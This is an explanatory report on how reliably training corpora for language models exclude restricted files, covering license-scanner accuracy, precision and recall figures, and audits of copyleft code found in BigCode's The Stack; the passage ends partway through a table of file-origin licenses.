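# How Reliably Training Corpora Can Honor Restrictions on Individual Files

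## What does it mean for a training corpus to honor a restriction on one file?

A pretraining corpus is the text a language model first learns from. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it acquires most of its grammar and general knowledge this way. Developers take the text mainly from the public internet. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that much of it is under copyright in most legal systems. Some of the people who created the text object to this use, and a small part of it could help someone build a weapon.

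Developers have responded by promising to exclude some material. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, released a collection of source code that was supposed to contain only files under permissive licenses. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes steps to apply opt-out signals from websites. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an earlier model, whose pretraining data the company had filtered for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". To keep any of these promises, a developer has to sort individual items, such as web pages, PDFs and source files. A file-level restriction is a rule on the use of one such item.

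### From crawl to training mix

Most text corpora start from a crawl, an automated copy of public web pages. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes one about every month. Its August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for each later step. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Filters for spam, adult sites, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass deleted passages that recur across documents, which brought the total to 9.7 billion. Copying on this scale is normal for the web. Removing exact duplicates alone cut *CuraWeb*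 (2026), a corpus drawn from twelve years of the same crawls, from 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion.

The Olmo team then added academic papers, code, mathematical pages and encyclopedia articles, for a pool of 9.97 billion documents, and sampled from it to make the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. In sampling, the team dropped low-scoring web pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, so the model trained on a typical code file about three times. A restricted file that passes the filters may therefore appear in the training data several times or not at all.

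Code corpora start from public repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. For *The Stack*, BigCode's first corpus, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues report downloading 137.36 million repositories from the hosting site GitHub. These held 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. For its successor, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) used Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of source code. After removing near-duplicates, they had 784 million files in 32 popular programming languages, and they trained their largest model on 528 million.

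Removing duplicates affects how a corpus honors restrictions, because copies of the same file can have different terms. Kocetkov and colleagues admitted a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive license. This rule admits permissive files that someone copied into a restricted project, but also restricted files that someone wrongly copied into a permissive one. The Olmo pipeline keeps the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies, which may not be the one on the original author's site.

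Later corpora also inherit labeling and filtering decisions from earlier ones. *OPEN-1B* (2026) took its code from The Stack v2, kept the files labeled permissive, and relied on the upstream releases for most other filtering. A file wrongly labeled permissive in 2024 can therefore be used to train a model two years later. Outsiders cannot even count the files used to train the largest commercial models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text but not the number of documents.

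### Three files and two standards of success

Suppose a programmer copies a C file from a project under the GNU General Public License (GPL) into her own project, then puts the whole project under the permissive MIT license. The GPL's restrictions still apply to the file. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) describes this kind of copying as a reason a corpus can record the wrong license for a file.

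Suppose a programmer asks BigCode to remove her short Python script, which is under the MIT license. The license permits reuse, so her restriction rests on consent. She does not want a model trained on her work, and BigCode offers to honor such requests. Her request is hard to carry out fully because other people may have legally copied the script into their own repositories. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on a model trained on The Stack, acknowledges that such copies are difficult to eliminate.

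The third file is a web page with instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Its author may be happy for anyone to read it, but a developer leaves it out because a model trained on it could help a user do the same.

For the GPL file and the Python script, success is judged file by file. A developer who promises to exclude copyleft code breaks that promise for any GPL file left in the corpus, however well the filter did on the rest and whether or not the model ever reproduces a line of it. The promise is broken regardless of how the law treats training on GPL code, which Kocetkov and colleagues report is in dispute. Some argue that a model trained on GPL code is a modification of that code and must carry the same license, while others argue that exceptions such as fair use in the United States cover training.

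For the pathogen page, success depends on what the trained model can do. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) aim for the largest possible drop on tests of harmful capability and the smallest possible drop on tests of harmless ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) sets a stricter goal for models whose weights anyone can download. Their ignorance should persist even when an attacker trains them further on dangerous text, a property called tamper resistance.

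A hazard filter could in principle miss many documents and still succeed, if what remains is too little to learn from. It could also catch every document its designers had in mind and fail, because the model learned the same knowledge by combining ordinary biology papers. The harm from removing too much also depends on the kind of file. A developer who accidentally removes a permissively licensed file loses a little data, but removing harmless biology may cause the model to lose abilities that users want, which is why Chen and colleagues made avoiding that loss part of the goal.

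### What licenses permit, and what silence means

Copyright gives the maker of an original work the exclusive right, with some exceptions, to copy it, distribute it and build on it. With a license, the maker permits others to do some of these things on stated terms.

A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, allows almost any reuse, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that anyone who redistributes the work must preserve the license text and notices. This is easy to do for a dataset. It is unclear what compliance would look like for a model, since tracing a model's output back to the training items behind it is still a research problem, as Kandpal and colleagues observe. Training only on permissively licensed files therefore doesn't settle whether a model complies with their licenses.

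A copyleft license, such as the GPL, allows reuse too, but requires that derived works come out under the same terms. Weak copyleft licenses are easy to misclassify. BigCode at first counted the MPL, LGPL and EPL as permissive, then learned that they are weak copyleft. The corrected version of *The Stack* (2022) uses a list of 193 permissive licenses, based on the classification of the Blue Oak Council, a group that rates software licenses. For text, Creative Commons licenses similarly range from near-total freedom to bans on commercial use or adaptation, and Kandpal and colleagues count only the freer ones as open.

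Many files come with no license. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* explains that default copyright rules then apply, so nobody else may reproduce, distribute or adapt the code. Publishing a public repository on GitHub does give other users the right to view it and to fork it, which means making their own copy on the site. *No License*, a page in a guide that GitHub created, adds that copyright exceptions may make permission unnecessary in particular situations. Whether training is one of them is again disputed.

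### Why the signal is coarser than the file

A corpus builder rarely finds terms attached to an individual file. People state terms once, for whatever unit they control, and software then applies those terms to every file in it.

On the web, restrictions are applied by site. A robots.txt file lists the addresses crawlers should avoid. OpenAI applies these signals where they exist for the domains in its public web datasets, and also uses a US government list of piracy markets to decide which websites to exclude. Anthropic's crawler respects robots.txt "where appropriate". Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received from publishers. A robots.txt file can name a single page, but only at its address on that site, so it doesn't cover copies of the same article elsewhere. An author who writes for someone else's site has no say in what the file contains.

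Programmers usually put one license file at the top of a repository, and GitHub's detector compares that file with a short list of known licenses. When GitHub's records gave no license for a repository, Lozhkov and colleagues ran a scanner on files likely to contain one, such as LICENSE or README, and applied the result to every file under the same path. This method can detect a separate license in a subfolder, but it would miss the GPL notice at the top of the copied C file because the scanner doesn't read ordinary source files.

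A dataset card, the page describing a dataset on a platform such as Hugging Face, typically gives one license for the whole collection. Kandpal and colleagues stress that this license may cover only the compilation. For example, the ODC-By license, common for large web corpora, does not extend to the individual documents, whose authors keep their rights.

Even a notice on the page can mislead, because a Creative Commons mark may apply to one photograph while the surrounding article is under full copyright. Extracting plain text from web pages also strips headers and footers, where such notices often appear, so a later user of the corpus may have no notice to check.

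Hazard is the exception because a classifier can detect it from a page's text, even though nobody labels the page as dangerous. The text of a source file, by contrast, may not show who wrote it or what terms apply to it.

### Admitting the approved or removing the flagged

A builder can act on these signals in two ways. With an approved list, the builder admits only items that carry an accepted mark. With a removal list, the builder takes out items that match a known problem and keeps the rest. An approved list therefore excludes items that nobody can classify, while a removal list keeps them.

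A corpus's rule for files with no detected license can determine whether it honors a restriction. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov and colleagues found no license in about 82 percent of the repositories they collected. They required a permissive license, which left roughly a tenth of the data by volume. For its successor, Lozhkov and colleagues excluded copyleft and commercial licenses but admitted unlicensed files alongside permissive ones. Under that rule, a GPL file whose license the scanner misses counts as unlicensed and is included. The earlier rule would have excluded that file, and would have admitted a GPL file only if the scanner mistook its license for a permissive one.

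*The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of German text, takes the strict approach of requiring an explicit open license for every document. It excludes datasets whose license might cover only the collection rather than the individual documents, which rules out most web crawls. An approved list can still admit documents with false licenses. If someone republishes a copyrighted book under an open license they had no right to grant, the book passes, a problem known as license laundering.

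Robots.txt, site blocklists and most hazard filters work as removal lists. Chen and colleagues, for instance, score each document for harmfulness and remove those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes such a filter more like an approved list, since only documents that look clearly harmless remain, but it also removes more useful text.

### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how well any of these methods works. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 files, 50 are restricted, and a filter removes 60.

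| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Unrestricted | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 files, 50 of them restricted, and a filter removes 60 files, 45 of them restricted. Prevalence is the restricted share of the corpus before filtering, 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of restricted files that the filter finds, 45 of 50, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of removed files that were restricted, 45 of 60, or 75 percent, and the other 15 are false alarms. Residual leakage is the restricted files that remain after filtering, given either as a count, five files, or as a share of the remaining corpus, 5 of 940, or about 0.53 percent.

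The leakage count follows from the size of the collection, the prevalence and the recall:

restricted files left = number of files × prevalence × (1 − recall)

The formula does not include precision. A filter can be right nearly every time it removes something and still leave most of the restricted material in place. For the license and consent cases, the count is the figure that matters, since each of the five files is a separate breach. If the rates stay the same, the count grows in proportion to the corpus. For a hazard, you cannot tell from either the count or the share whether the model has learned the dangerous skill.

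Precision also depends on how rare the restricted files are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were restricted and the filter kept the same error rates, it would catch nine and wrongly flag about 16 others, so precision would fall from 75 percent to about 37 percent. Precision measured on a test set with many restricted files may therefore be a poor guide to precision on a corpus with few.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the files the filter removed. To estimate recall, the reviewer has to find files the filter kept but should have removed, and in this small example that is only one kept file in 188.

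## How accurately can software identify the license of a source file?

A source file that states its license usually does so in a comment at the top. The comment may contain the full text, which is practical for short permissive licenses such as MIT and the BSD family, or it may only name a license or point to another file. *A Sentence-Matching Method for Automatic License Identification of Source Code Files* (German, Manabe and Inoue, 2010) examined about 30,000 files from projects such as Linux and Mozilla to see how programmers write these notices. It found licenses that were misspelled, reworded, or had a condition added or removed, and comments that contained several licenses. Some copies of the MIT license left out "sell" from the list of permitted uses, so a license scanner has to detect a missing verb like this one while ignoring trivial differences such as a changed comma.

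Scanners identify declared licenses much more reliably than in-code licenses. A declared license is stated for a whole repository, either in GitHub's settings or in a top-level license or readme file. An in-code license is stated inside the repository's files, such as in the GPL notice at the top of a copied C file, and can differ from the declared license.

### How the scanners work

German and colleagues built a scanner called Ninka, which matches a notice sentence by sentence:

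1. Extract the comment at the top of the file, or the first 1,000 lines if Ninka cannot parse comments in that programming language.
2. Split the text into sentences.
3. Replace common variants of a phrase with one standard wording.
4. Discard every sentence that contains none of 82 keywords, such as "license" or "disclaimer". If no sentence remains, report that the file has no license.
5. Compare each remaining sentence with 427 patterns for sentences from known licenses, and mark it as unknown if none fits.
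6. Compare the resulting sequence with 126 rules, which cover 112 licenses. If no rule fits, report an unknown license.

German and colleagues illustrate Ninka with a seven-sentence notice from Apple. Ninka discards one sentence, a bare copyright line, because it has no keyword. Five of the others match the two-clause BSD license in the right order, and the last is an "all rights reserved" line that often accompanies that license, so Ninka labels the file BSD2. German and colleagues chose to favor precision, so when the wording is unfamiliar, Ninka reports an unknown license instead of choosing the nearest one.

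Nomos, a scanner in the Linux Foundation's FOSSology toolkit, uses keywords to find passages that may concern licensing. It then applies regular expressions (patterns that each match a range of wordings) to decide which license a passage refers to. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 80 papers on license management, reports that Nomos had rules for more than 1,700 licenses by 2025. Someone has to write those rules, and strict patterns can fail on a small spelling error.

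ScanCode, which the AboutCode project maintains, compares the text of each file with an index of license texts, notices and short references. It matches sequences of tokens. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* describes the looser strategies it falls back on when the text is incomplete or formatted differently. Its index held 1,879 license texts in 2022, while GitHub's detector recognizes 49 licenses. ScanCode looks for any hint of a license, even a bare name, so it finds more licenses but also produces more false alarms.

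Jahanshahi, Reid and colleagues (2024), in *OSS License Identification at Scale*, used winnowing, a technique from plagiarism detection. They took every distinct file whose path contained the word "license", about 10 million files, from World of Code, a nearly complete collection of public version histories that Jahanshahi and Mockus also used to audit The Stack v2. For each file, a program converts the words into numbers called hashes, slides a window along them, and keeps the smallest hash in each window as one of the file's fingerprints. Editing a few words changes only a few fingerprints, so a lightly edited license still resembles the original.

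The program then compares the fingerprints with those of known licenses, taken from the lists of the Open Source Initiative and SPDX, a standard catalog of license names. The similarity score is

S = c(A ∩ B) / c(A ∪ B)

where A is the set of fingerprints from the file, B is the set from the known license, and c counts the members of a set. The score is the number of shared fingerprints divided by the number of distinct fingerprints in either text. Identical texts score 1.

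Jahanshahi and colleagues accept a match when the similarity score S is at least 0.85. Suppose a license has 200 fingerprints and a programmer appends a clause that adds 20 more. The score is 200/220, or 0.91, so the text still matches the original license. A clause that adds 50 fingerprints lowers the score to 0.80, and the match fails. A short clause forbidding commercial use could therefore go unnoticed.

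The team set the threshold by comparing samples of matches by hand. Matches scoring below 0.80 often differed in substance. Above 0.80, the team examined 160 matches, 20 for each of eight combinations of score and length, and found two with extra clauses that could change the terms. One scored between 0.80 and 0.85 and the other between 0.85 and 0.90, so the second would still pass. The team calls such cases extremely rare above the threshold, but 20 matches per group is too few to establish this. A group with no bad match among 20 could still have a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The rate is probably much lower for the 4.5 million short files that scored above 0.95, since they have little room for an extra clause.

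### What Ninka's "recall" counts

German and colleagues tested the license scanner Ninka on 250 source files, each from a different randomly chosen application in Debian, a large collection of free software. To keep the test fair, an author who did not maintain Ninka identified the licenses by hand and then ran Ninka and three other scanners. An answer counted as correct only if the scanner named every license in the file with the right version, or correctly found none.

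| Scanner | Correct | Wrong | Unknown | "Recall" | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ninka | 200 | 7 | 43 | 82.3% | 96.6% |
| FOSSology 1.0 | 137 | 112 | 1 | 99.2% | 55.0% |
| ohcount | 83 | 167 | 0 | 100% | 33.2% |
| OSLC | 57 | 193 | 0 | 100% | 22.8% |

The recall column does not give the share of licenses that each scanner found. German and colleagues divided the correct answers by the correct and unknown answers together, which for Ninka is 200 out of 243. Only an explicit "unknown" lowers the figure. If a scanner reports that a GPL file has no license, the answer counts as wrong and lowers precision instead. OSLC therefore has perfect recall even though it got 193 of the 250 files wrong, because it never answers "unknown". German and colleagues print its precision as 29.5 percent, but their own counts give 22.8 percent. (FOSSology's poor precision says little about Nomos,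 since the version in this test used a different algorithm, borrowed from protein alignment.)

The counts set a lower limit of 72 percent on recall in the usual sense. About 28 percent of the files, or 71, had no license. If Ninka was right about all 71, its other 129 correct answers came from the 179 files that had a license, which is 72 percent. If Ninka answered "unknown" for some of the files without a license, recall was higher.

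For someone building a corpus, an "unknown" result is much less dangerous than a wrong answer, because a cautious builder can leave the file out. German and colleagues describe six of Ninka's wrong answers, although their table counts seven. In three, Ninka found one of the file's licenses but missed another, and in the other three it reported no license where there was one. A strict builder using Ninka would have lost up to 43 of 250 files but seldom let a restricted file through unnoticed. Ninka was last updated in 2017, so it is no longer an option for new licenses.

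German and colleagues also ran Ninka on 794,622 Debian files, without checking its results by hand. It reported an unknown license for 15.9 percent, close to the 17.2 percent in the small test. It found no license in another 210,147 files, which tended to be short. One developer said he saw no need for a notice in very small files. No scanner can recover terms that a file does not state, so a corpus builder has to use the declared license for these files or leave them out.

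### Source files are harder than license files

*Open Source License Inconsistencies on GitHub* (Wolter, Barcomb and colleagues, 2022) reports the most useful test of Nomos and ScanCode. In April 2020 the team collected 1,000 random GitHub repositories that also appeared in OpenHub, a directory of open-source projects. The first author read 500 files and the declared licenses of 250 repositories, and the team compared his findings with the scanners' output. They also tested a hybrid that relied mainly on licenses both scanners agreed on. For declared licenses, they combined both scanners with GitHub's own record.

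| What the team tested | Recall | Precision | Wholly correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In-code, Nomos | 0.77 | 0.83 | 461 of 500 files |
| In-code, ScanCode | 0.79 | 0.75 | 459 of 500 files |
| In-code, hybrid | 0.75 | 0.86 | 462 of 500 files |
| Declared, combined | 0.90 | 0.98 | 231 of 250 repositories |

Both scanners got about 92 percent of files entirely right but missed more than a fifth of the licenses, which is possible because most of the files had no license to find. Wolter and colleagues do not give the underlying counts, but their ratios fit a total of about 160 licenses in the 500 files. On that estimate, Nomos found 123 and missed 37, and ScanCode found 126 and missed 34. At least 340 files must then have had no license, so a program that always answered "none" would have gotten at least 68 percent of files entirely right with a recall of zero.

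With only 160 licenses, each recall figure could easily be off by six percentage points in either direction, so the three-license difference between Nomos and ScanCode is no reason to prefer one for its recall. But ScanCode produced more false alarms, about 43 compared with 26 for Nomos.

If ScanCode's recall of 0.79 held for GPL notices, a builder who scanned 10,000 GPL files in MIT-licensed repositories would miss about 2,100 of them. The builder would then probably admit those files under the repository's declared license. Admitting only permissively licensed repositories would not exclude these files, because the MIT license is permissive.

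That estimate may be too pessimistic. Wolter and colleagues counted a wrong version number as an error, even when a scanner confused "GPL version 2 only" with "version 2 or later", which are both copyleft. They also ignored answers such as "unknown license", which a corpus builder could use as a reason to exclude the file. They did not report recall separately for copyleft licenses, the rate that matters most to a builder. The test also relies on one person's reading of the files, and larger projects supplied more of the files.

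ScanCode does far better on documents that contain a full license than on source files. Gonzalez-Barahona, Montes-Leon and colleagues (2023), in *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)*, collected 6.9 million distinct files with names such as LICENSE or COPYING and examined 8,102 of them by hand. ScanCode was wrong about 121, or 2.7 percent, of the plain-text documents that contained the full text of one license. In 42 of these cases, the license had no ScanCode identifier. The study was not designed to evaluate ScanCode, and its annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as a ScanCode error. Most of the documents were also variants of the short and familiar MIT license. Even so, the error rate is so far below the one for source files that the type of text clearly matters.

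An earlier thesis shows why licenses are harder to identify in source files. Wolter (2019), in *A Comparison Study of Open Source License Crawler*, ran six scanners on 75 popular projects. ScanCode reported 82,105 licenses and FOSSology 67,779, while a tool called licensee reported only 131 because it checks only files likely to be about licensing. ScanCode and FOSSology agreed on 83 percent of their combined results. Wolter read 25 of the cases where they disagreed. Several were notices that a "BSD-style license" in the LICENSE file applied. That description fits several licenses, and neither scanner opened the LICENSE file to see which one it was. In another case, both scanners flagged the GPL in the zlib library's FAQ, which mentioned a GPL component only to ask whether the GPL then covered all of zlib.

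Agreement between scanners is weak evidence that they are right, because two programs that match words can make the same mistake on the same sentence. In the later study, requiring agreement raised precision to 0.86 but lowered recall to 0.75, which is a poor tradeoff for anyone trying to keep restricted files out.

### Repositories whose files disagree with their license

In March 2021, developers discovered that mimemagic, a small library under the MIT license, contained material from a GPL project. A merge tool had stripped the copyright notice. The web framework Ruby on Rails and 172 other packages depended on mimemagic, and the problem affected an estimated 577,000 repositories.

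Wolter and colleagues called a repository inconsistent if its files contained a license that its declaration did not include. Of their 1,000 repositories, the hybrid method classified 420 as inconsistent, Nomos 436 and ScanCode 549.

These totals include many repositories that declared no license, so their files had no declaration to contradict. Of the 573 repositories that did declare one, 218 to 307 (38 to 54 percent) contained a further license, depending on the scanner. Scanner errors also affect these figures, because a license counted if the scanner found it anywhere in the repository. The average repository had almost 400 files, so one false detection could make a consistent repository look inconsistent. This helps explain why ScanCode, which had lower precision, gave the highest count.

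For a corpus of permissive code, the important cases are repositories that declare a permissive license but contain copyleft files. Wolter and colleagues put these at about ten percent, but they are inconsistent about what the percentage refers to. In the abstract, it is ten percent of the inconsistent repositories, which would be 42 to 55 of the 1,000 sampled. In the introduction and conclusion, it is ten percent of the whole sample, or about 100. They never give the number of repositories. The hybrid method found 255 pairs of a permissive declared license with a strong copyleft in-code license, but one repository can contribute many pairs, so this total fits either reading. The safest summary is that the scanners flagged somewhere between 4 and 10 percent of repositories.

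Some of those flags are surely mistaken. The team repeated the scan on five of the most popular code projects on GitHub and read some of the apparent conflicts. Many were false alarms. Some files offered a choice between two licenses, and others mentioned a license that no longer applied. In TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the scan flagged a function because its name contained the letters "lgpl". The team did find a genuine GPL file in Oh My Zsh, a collection of command-line tools that declares the MIT license. The scanners could not detect code copied without its license notice, so the true share of repositories with copyleft code could also be higher than the scans indicate.

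### The World of Code check

Jahanshahi and colleagues checked their fingerprinting method at the project level. They sampled 1,000 of about 130 million projects and had graduate students review them as a class assignment, which produced usable answers for 580. The method had found a license in 291 of these, and the students confirmed 210, for a precision of 72 percent. Of the 289 projects where the method had found nothing, 22 did have a license, so recall was 91 percent.

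The team then excluded three groups of errors:

- They dropped 39 rejected projects that no longer existed on GitHub.
- They dropped 11 rejected projects whose latest version had no license, since an earlier version might have had one. Together with the deleted projects, this raised precision to 87 percent.
- They dropped 12 missed projects that only mentioned a license, for instance in a readme file, without including its text. This raised recall to 95 percent.

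Excluding the deleted projects is fair, since nobody could check them. But the team reports no deleted projects among the 289 without a match, though there were probably some. If the students recorded those as having no license, the method looked better than it was.

Whether the other exclusions are fair depends on the use. World of Code records when a license entered a project, so a license that later disappeared is not necessarily an error in that record. It is an error for a builder who copies the latest version and relies on that license. Similarly, a text-matching method cannot reasonably be expected to find a license without its text, but a builder would still want to know the terms of a project that names the GPL in its readme. For a corpus built from current versions, the better estimates are 83 percent precision, excluding only the deleted projects, and the original 91 percent recall.

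Even these figures measure an easier task than identifying a file's license. The published results record whether a project had a license, so they do not show how often the method confused one license with another. The search also covered only files with "license" in their path, which leaves out most notices in source files.

### Language models and current scanners

A language model could in principle handle many of the cases that defeat pattern matching. It could distinguish a question about the GPL from a license notice, or open the LICENSE file that a header points to. Published tests of this are hard to find. Li and colleagues list eleven methods for identifying a license by name, from papers up to September 2024, and none uses a large language model. Newer studies mostly test how models interpret a license whose text is supplied.

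Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, gave models the text of 124 software licenses and asked what each permits, forbids or requires on 23 points, such as commercial use. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 85 to 88 percent, compared with 76 percent for an earlier specialized tool. The team used GitHub's own template matching to identify which license a GitHub repository had. *ClauseBench* (2025) also tests the reading of clauses, using 3,396 labeled clauses from 634 licenses.

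This ability could still help with altered licenses, which fingerprinting handles poorly. Wang and colleagues made 620 variants of the licenses by reversing a single term in each, for example from "can" to "cannot". The models' F1 scores fell only slightly, to between 83 and 86 percent, but the score covers all the terms in a license and only one had changed, so a model could miss every altered term and still score well. The tested models are also old by now, and current ones may do better. For a whole code corpus, a builder would probably first run a scanner that needs little compute, then use a model only for the notices the scanner could not resolve.

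The accuracy of current scanners is uncertain too. ScanCode has changed since Wolter and colleagues collected their repositories in 2020, and AboutCode's public license index, *ScanCode LicenseDB*, now includes an Adobe license dated 2026. Ombredanne, ScanCode's lead maintainer, cites more than 40,000 automated tests of license detection in *An AI agent ported our codebase from Python to Rust*. Such tests guard against new errors in cases the developers already know about, but they don't measure what share of licenses ScanCode would find in a random sample of files.

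An AI agent translated ScanCode into another programming language, and the translation's developers advertised it as 10 to 100 times faster. In a 2026 post, Ombredanne replies that the new version skips files and misses licenses, and he calls for benchmark suites to test such claims. He has an interest in the outcome, and outsiders have no standard test that could help settle the dispute. Wolter noted in 2019 that the field had no gold standard for comparing scanners, and there still seems to be none for source files. The closest substitute is the 8,102 documents that Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues labeled by hand, but these are mostly license files, which scanners identify well.

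## How much restricted code remains in corpora built to exclude it?

For the first two versions of The Stack, BigCode judged a source file by the licenses it found elsewhere in the repository, so a GPL notice at the top of the file had no effect on whether the file was included. One later audit matched 6.14 percent of the files in version 1 with files from copyleft projects, and another traced 0.5 percent of version 2 to projects with restrictive licenses. The audits counted different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that version 2 is cleaner.

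### How BigCode selected files

*The Stack*, by Kocetkov and colleagues, describes two sources of license information for version 1. For 26.4 million repositories, the owner had set a license through GitHub's website. For the other 110.9 million, the team ran go-license-detector, a program that looks for license files and guesses which license each one contains. A repository counted as permissive only if the best guess for every license file was a permissive license. The team then admitted a file if at least one repository containing it was permissive.

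For version 2, GitHub's records covered only 3 percent of the repositories, so Lozhkov and colleagues relied almost entirely on the licenses ScanCode detected in license and readme files. They again dropped copyleft code, because there was relatively little of it and it was unclear how the copyleft community felt about training, but this time they kept files with no detected license.

Under this rule, version 2 keeps unlicensed files and drops GPL ones, even though the GPL allows copying on certain conditions and the owner of an unlicensed file has allowed almost nothing. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on the dataset's Hugging Face page, a user calls the copying of unlicensed code "an obvious copyright violation." The violation is less obvious than the user claims, because a copyright exception may cover training, but no license shows that the owner agreed to the copying.

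### How a copied file loses its license

The programmer in the earlier example copies only a C file from a GPL project into her own MIT repository. She leaves behind the LICENSE file containing the GPL's terms, which is at the top of the original repository. A reader can still see the restriction if the C file has a GPL notice in its opening comment. Otherwise, nothing in her repository shows that the file was ever under the GPL.

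BigCode's crawler then finds the same file in both repositories. Under the rule for version 1, the GPL project fails and hers passes, so the corpus includes one copy of the file, listed under her repository and license. If several permissive repositories contain the file, the corpus lists only the first alphabetically, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*.

Under the rule for version 2, ScanCode reads her LICENSE file, and the pipeline labels the whole repository as MIT, including the C file. If she had never chosen a license, the pipeline would have labeled the file as unlicensed and admitted it anyway. She could probably have kept the file out by putting it in a separate folder with a copy of the GPL, because ScanCode would have found a copyleft license covering that folder.

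Someone who later trains a model on the corpus sees an MIT file with a link to her repository. They can discover the GPL project only by comparing the file with code from other repositories, as both audits did.

### Files that also appear in GPL projects

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, built a comparison set of code under strong copyleft licenses, which apply to the whole of a derived work rather than only to the modified parts of the original code. They downloaded up to 10,000 GitHub repositories for each of 32 programming languages, all under the GPL or the AGPL, a variant of the GPL for software used over a network. This gave them 35 million files.

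Two checks covered six public corpora. One computed a SHA-256 hash for every file. In practice, two files have the same hash only if they are identical. The other check searched the opening comment of each file for the names of the GPL and AGPL. The Stack and RedPajama were meant to include only permissive code, while the other four corpora also contain copyleft code.

| Corpus | Permissive only? | Files (millions) | Identical to a file in a GPL or AGPL project | Opens with a GPL or AGPL notice |
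|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The Stack v1 | Intended | 262.7 | 6.14% | 0.78% |
| RedPajama | Intended | 28.8 | 5.49% | 0.05% |
| The Pile | No | 18.0 | 22.80% | 4.56% |
| CodeParrot | No | 18.7 | 14.34% | 15.21% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 115.1 | 4.81% | 6.56% |
| CodeClippy | No | 71.1 | 11.24% | 3.97% |

Judging by the notices, choosing permissive repositories kept out a lot of restricted code. The rates in the four unfiltered corpora are 5 to 19 times as high as the rate in The Stack, although the corpora differ in their mix of programming languages and CodeParrot contains only Python. But 0.78 percent of The Stack is 2.07 million files, and BigCode could have found them with the same simple text search. Some are surely false alarms. For example, a notice that offers a choice between the GPL and MIT would match the search, although anyone may use the file under MIT.

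The Stack has a higher rate of duplicates than GitHub-Code, even though GitHub-Code's builders did no license filtering. If most of the duplicates were GPL files, a filter that removed most GPL notices should have reduced them too.

An identical copy keeps its opening comment, so at most 2.07 million of the 16.1 million duplicates in The Stack can open with a GPL or AGPL notice. At least 14 million, or 87 percent, have no such notice. Some of these are GPL files whose authors stated the license only once, at the top of the project, and others were never under the GPL.

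A GPL project may lawfully contain files under a permissive license. If its developers include an MIT library, they have to keep the library's notice, but everyone else can still use those files under MIT. The same library may be in thousands of permissive repositories, and this audit counts every one of its files as a duplicate. The hash comparison also can't show who copied from whom, or whether an author released the same file in two projects under different licenses. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that a duplicate does not prove a violation.

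Ordinary sharing of this kind must be very common. The Stack contains each distinct file only once, so 16.1 million matches mean that at least 46 percent of the 35 million files from GPL and AGPL projects have an identical copy in The Stack. Programmers are unlikely to have wrongly copied nearly half of this code into permissive projects. Most of the matches are more likely to be libraries, templates and other widely shared files.

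The audit also misses many real copies. Changing the indentation from four spaces to two prevents a match, and so does removing the license notice. The comparison set was incomplete. It held at most about 250,000 repositories, while BigCode's detector had found version 3 of the GPL alone in about 550,000. The team also downloaded its files later than BigCode did, so a file that had changed in the meantime would not match. The 6.14 percent is therefore a lower bound on copying between these projects and the corpus, as the team intended, but not on license violations.

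Katzy and colleagues also searched the opening comments for other signs that an author objected to copying. They found matches in 5.07 million files in The Stack, or 6.54 percent of the files with an opening comment. Some of the matching comments are plainly restrictive, such as one in RedPajama that calls the software proprietary and confidential. But the search phrases included "following conditions are met," which is part of the standard BSD license, so an unknown share of the 5.07 million are ordinary permissive notices. This makes the figure of little use as a measure of restricted code.

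### Tracing files to their first known project

Jahanshahi and Mockus tried to identify the project where each file in The Stack v2 first appeared. They looked up the files in World of Code's record of commits (dated sets of changes). When several projects contained an identical file, they treated the project that committed it earliest as its origin. If the corpus recorded a different project, they compared the two projects' licenses.

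Of 582,933,549 distinct files, 90,303,809 had been reused, meaning they appeared in more than one project. For 60,871,173 of these, or 67 percent, the corpus recorded a project other than the origin. A wrong origin matters for licensing only if the two projects' license terms differ. The table gives the licenses for the files with a wrong origin, both in the full set and in a smaller training set that BigCode had filtered and deduplicated more heavily.

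| License in The Stack v2 | License of the first known project | Full set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 26,604,621 | 3,269,149 |
| Permissive | Permissive | 11,806,107 | 1,149,140 |
| Permissive | None | 10,257,891 | 721,920 |
| None | Permissive | 9,309,959 | 658,085 |
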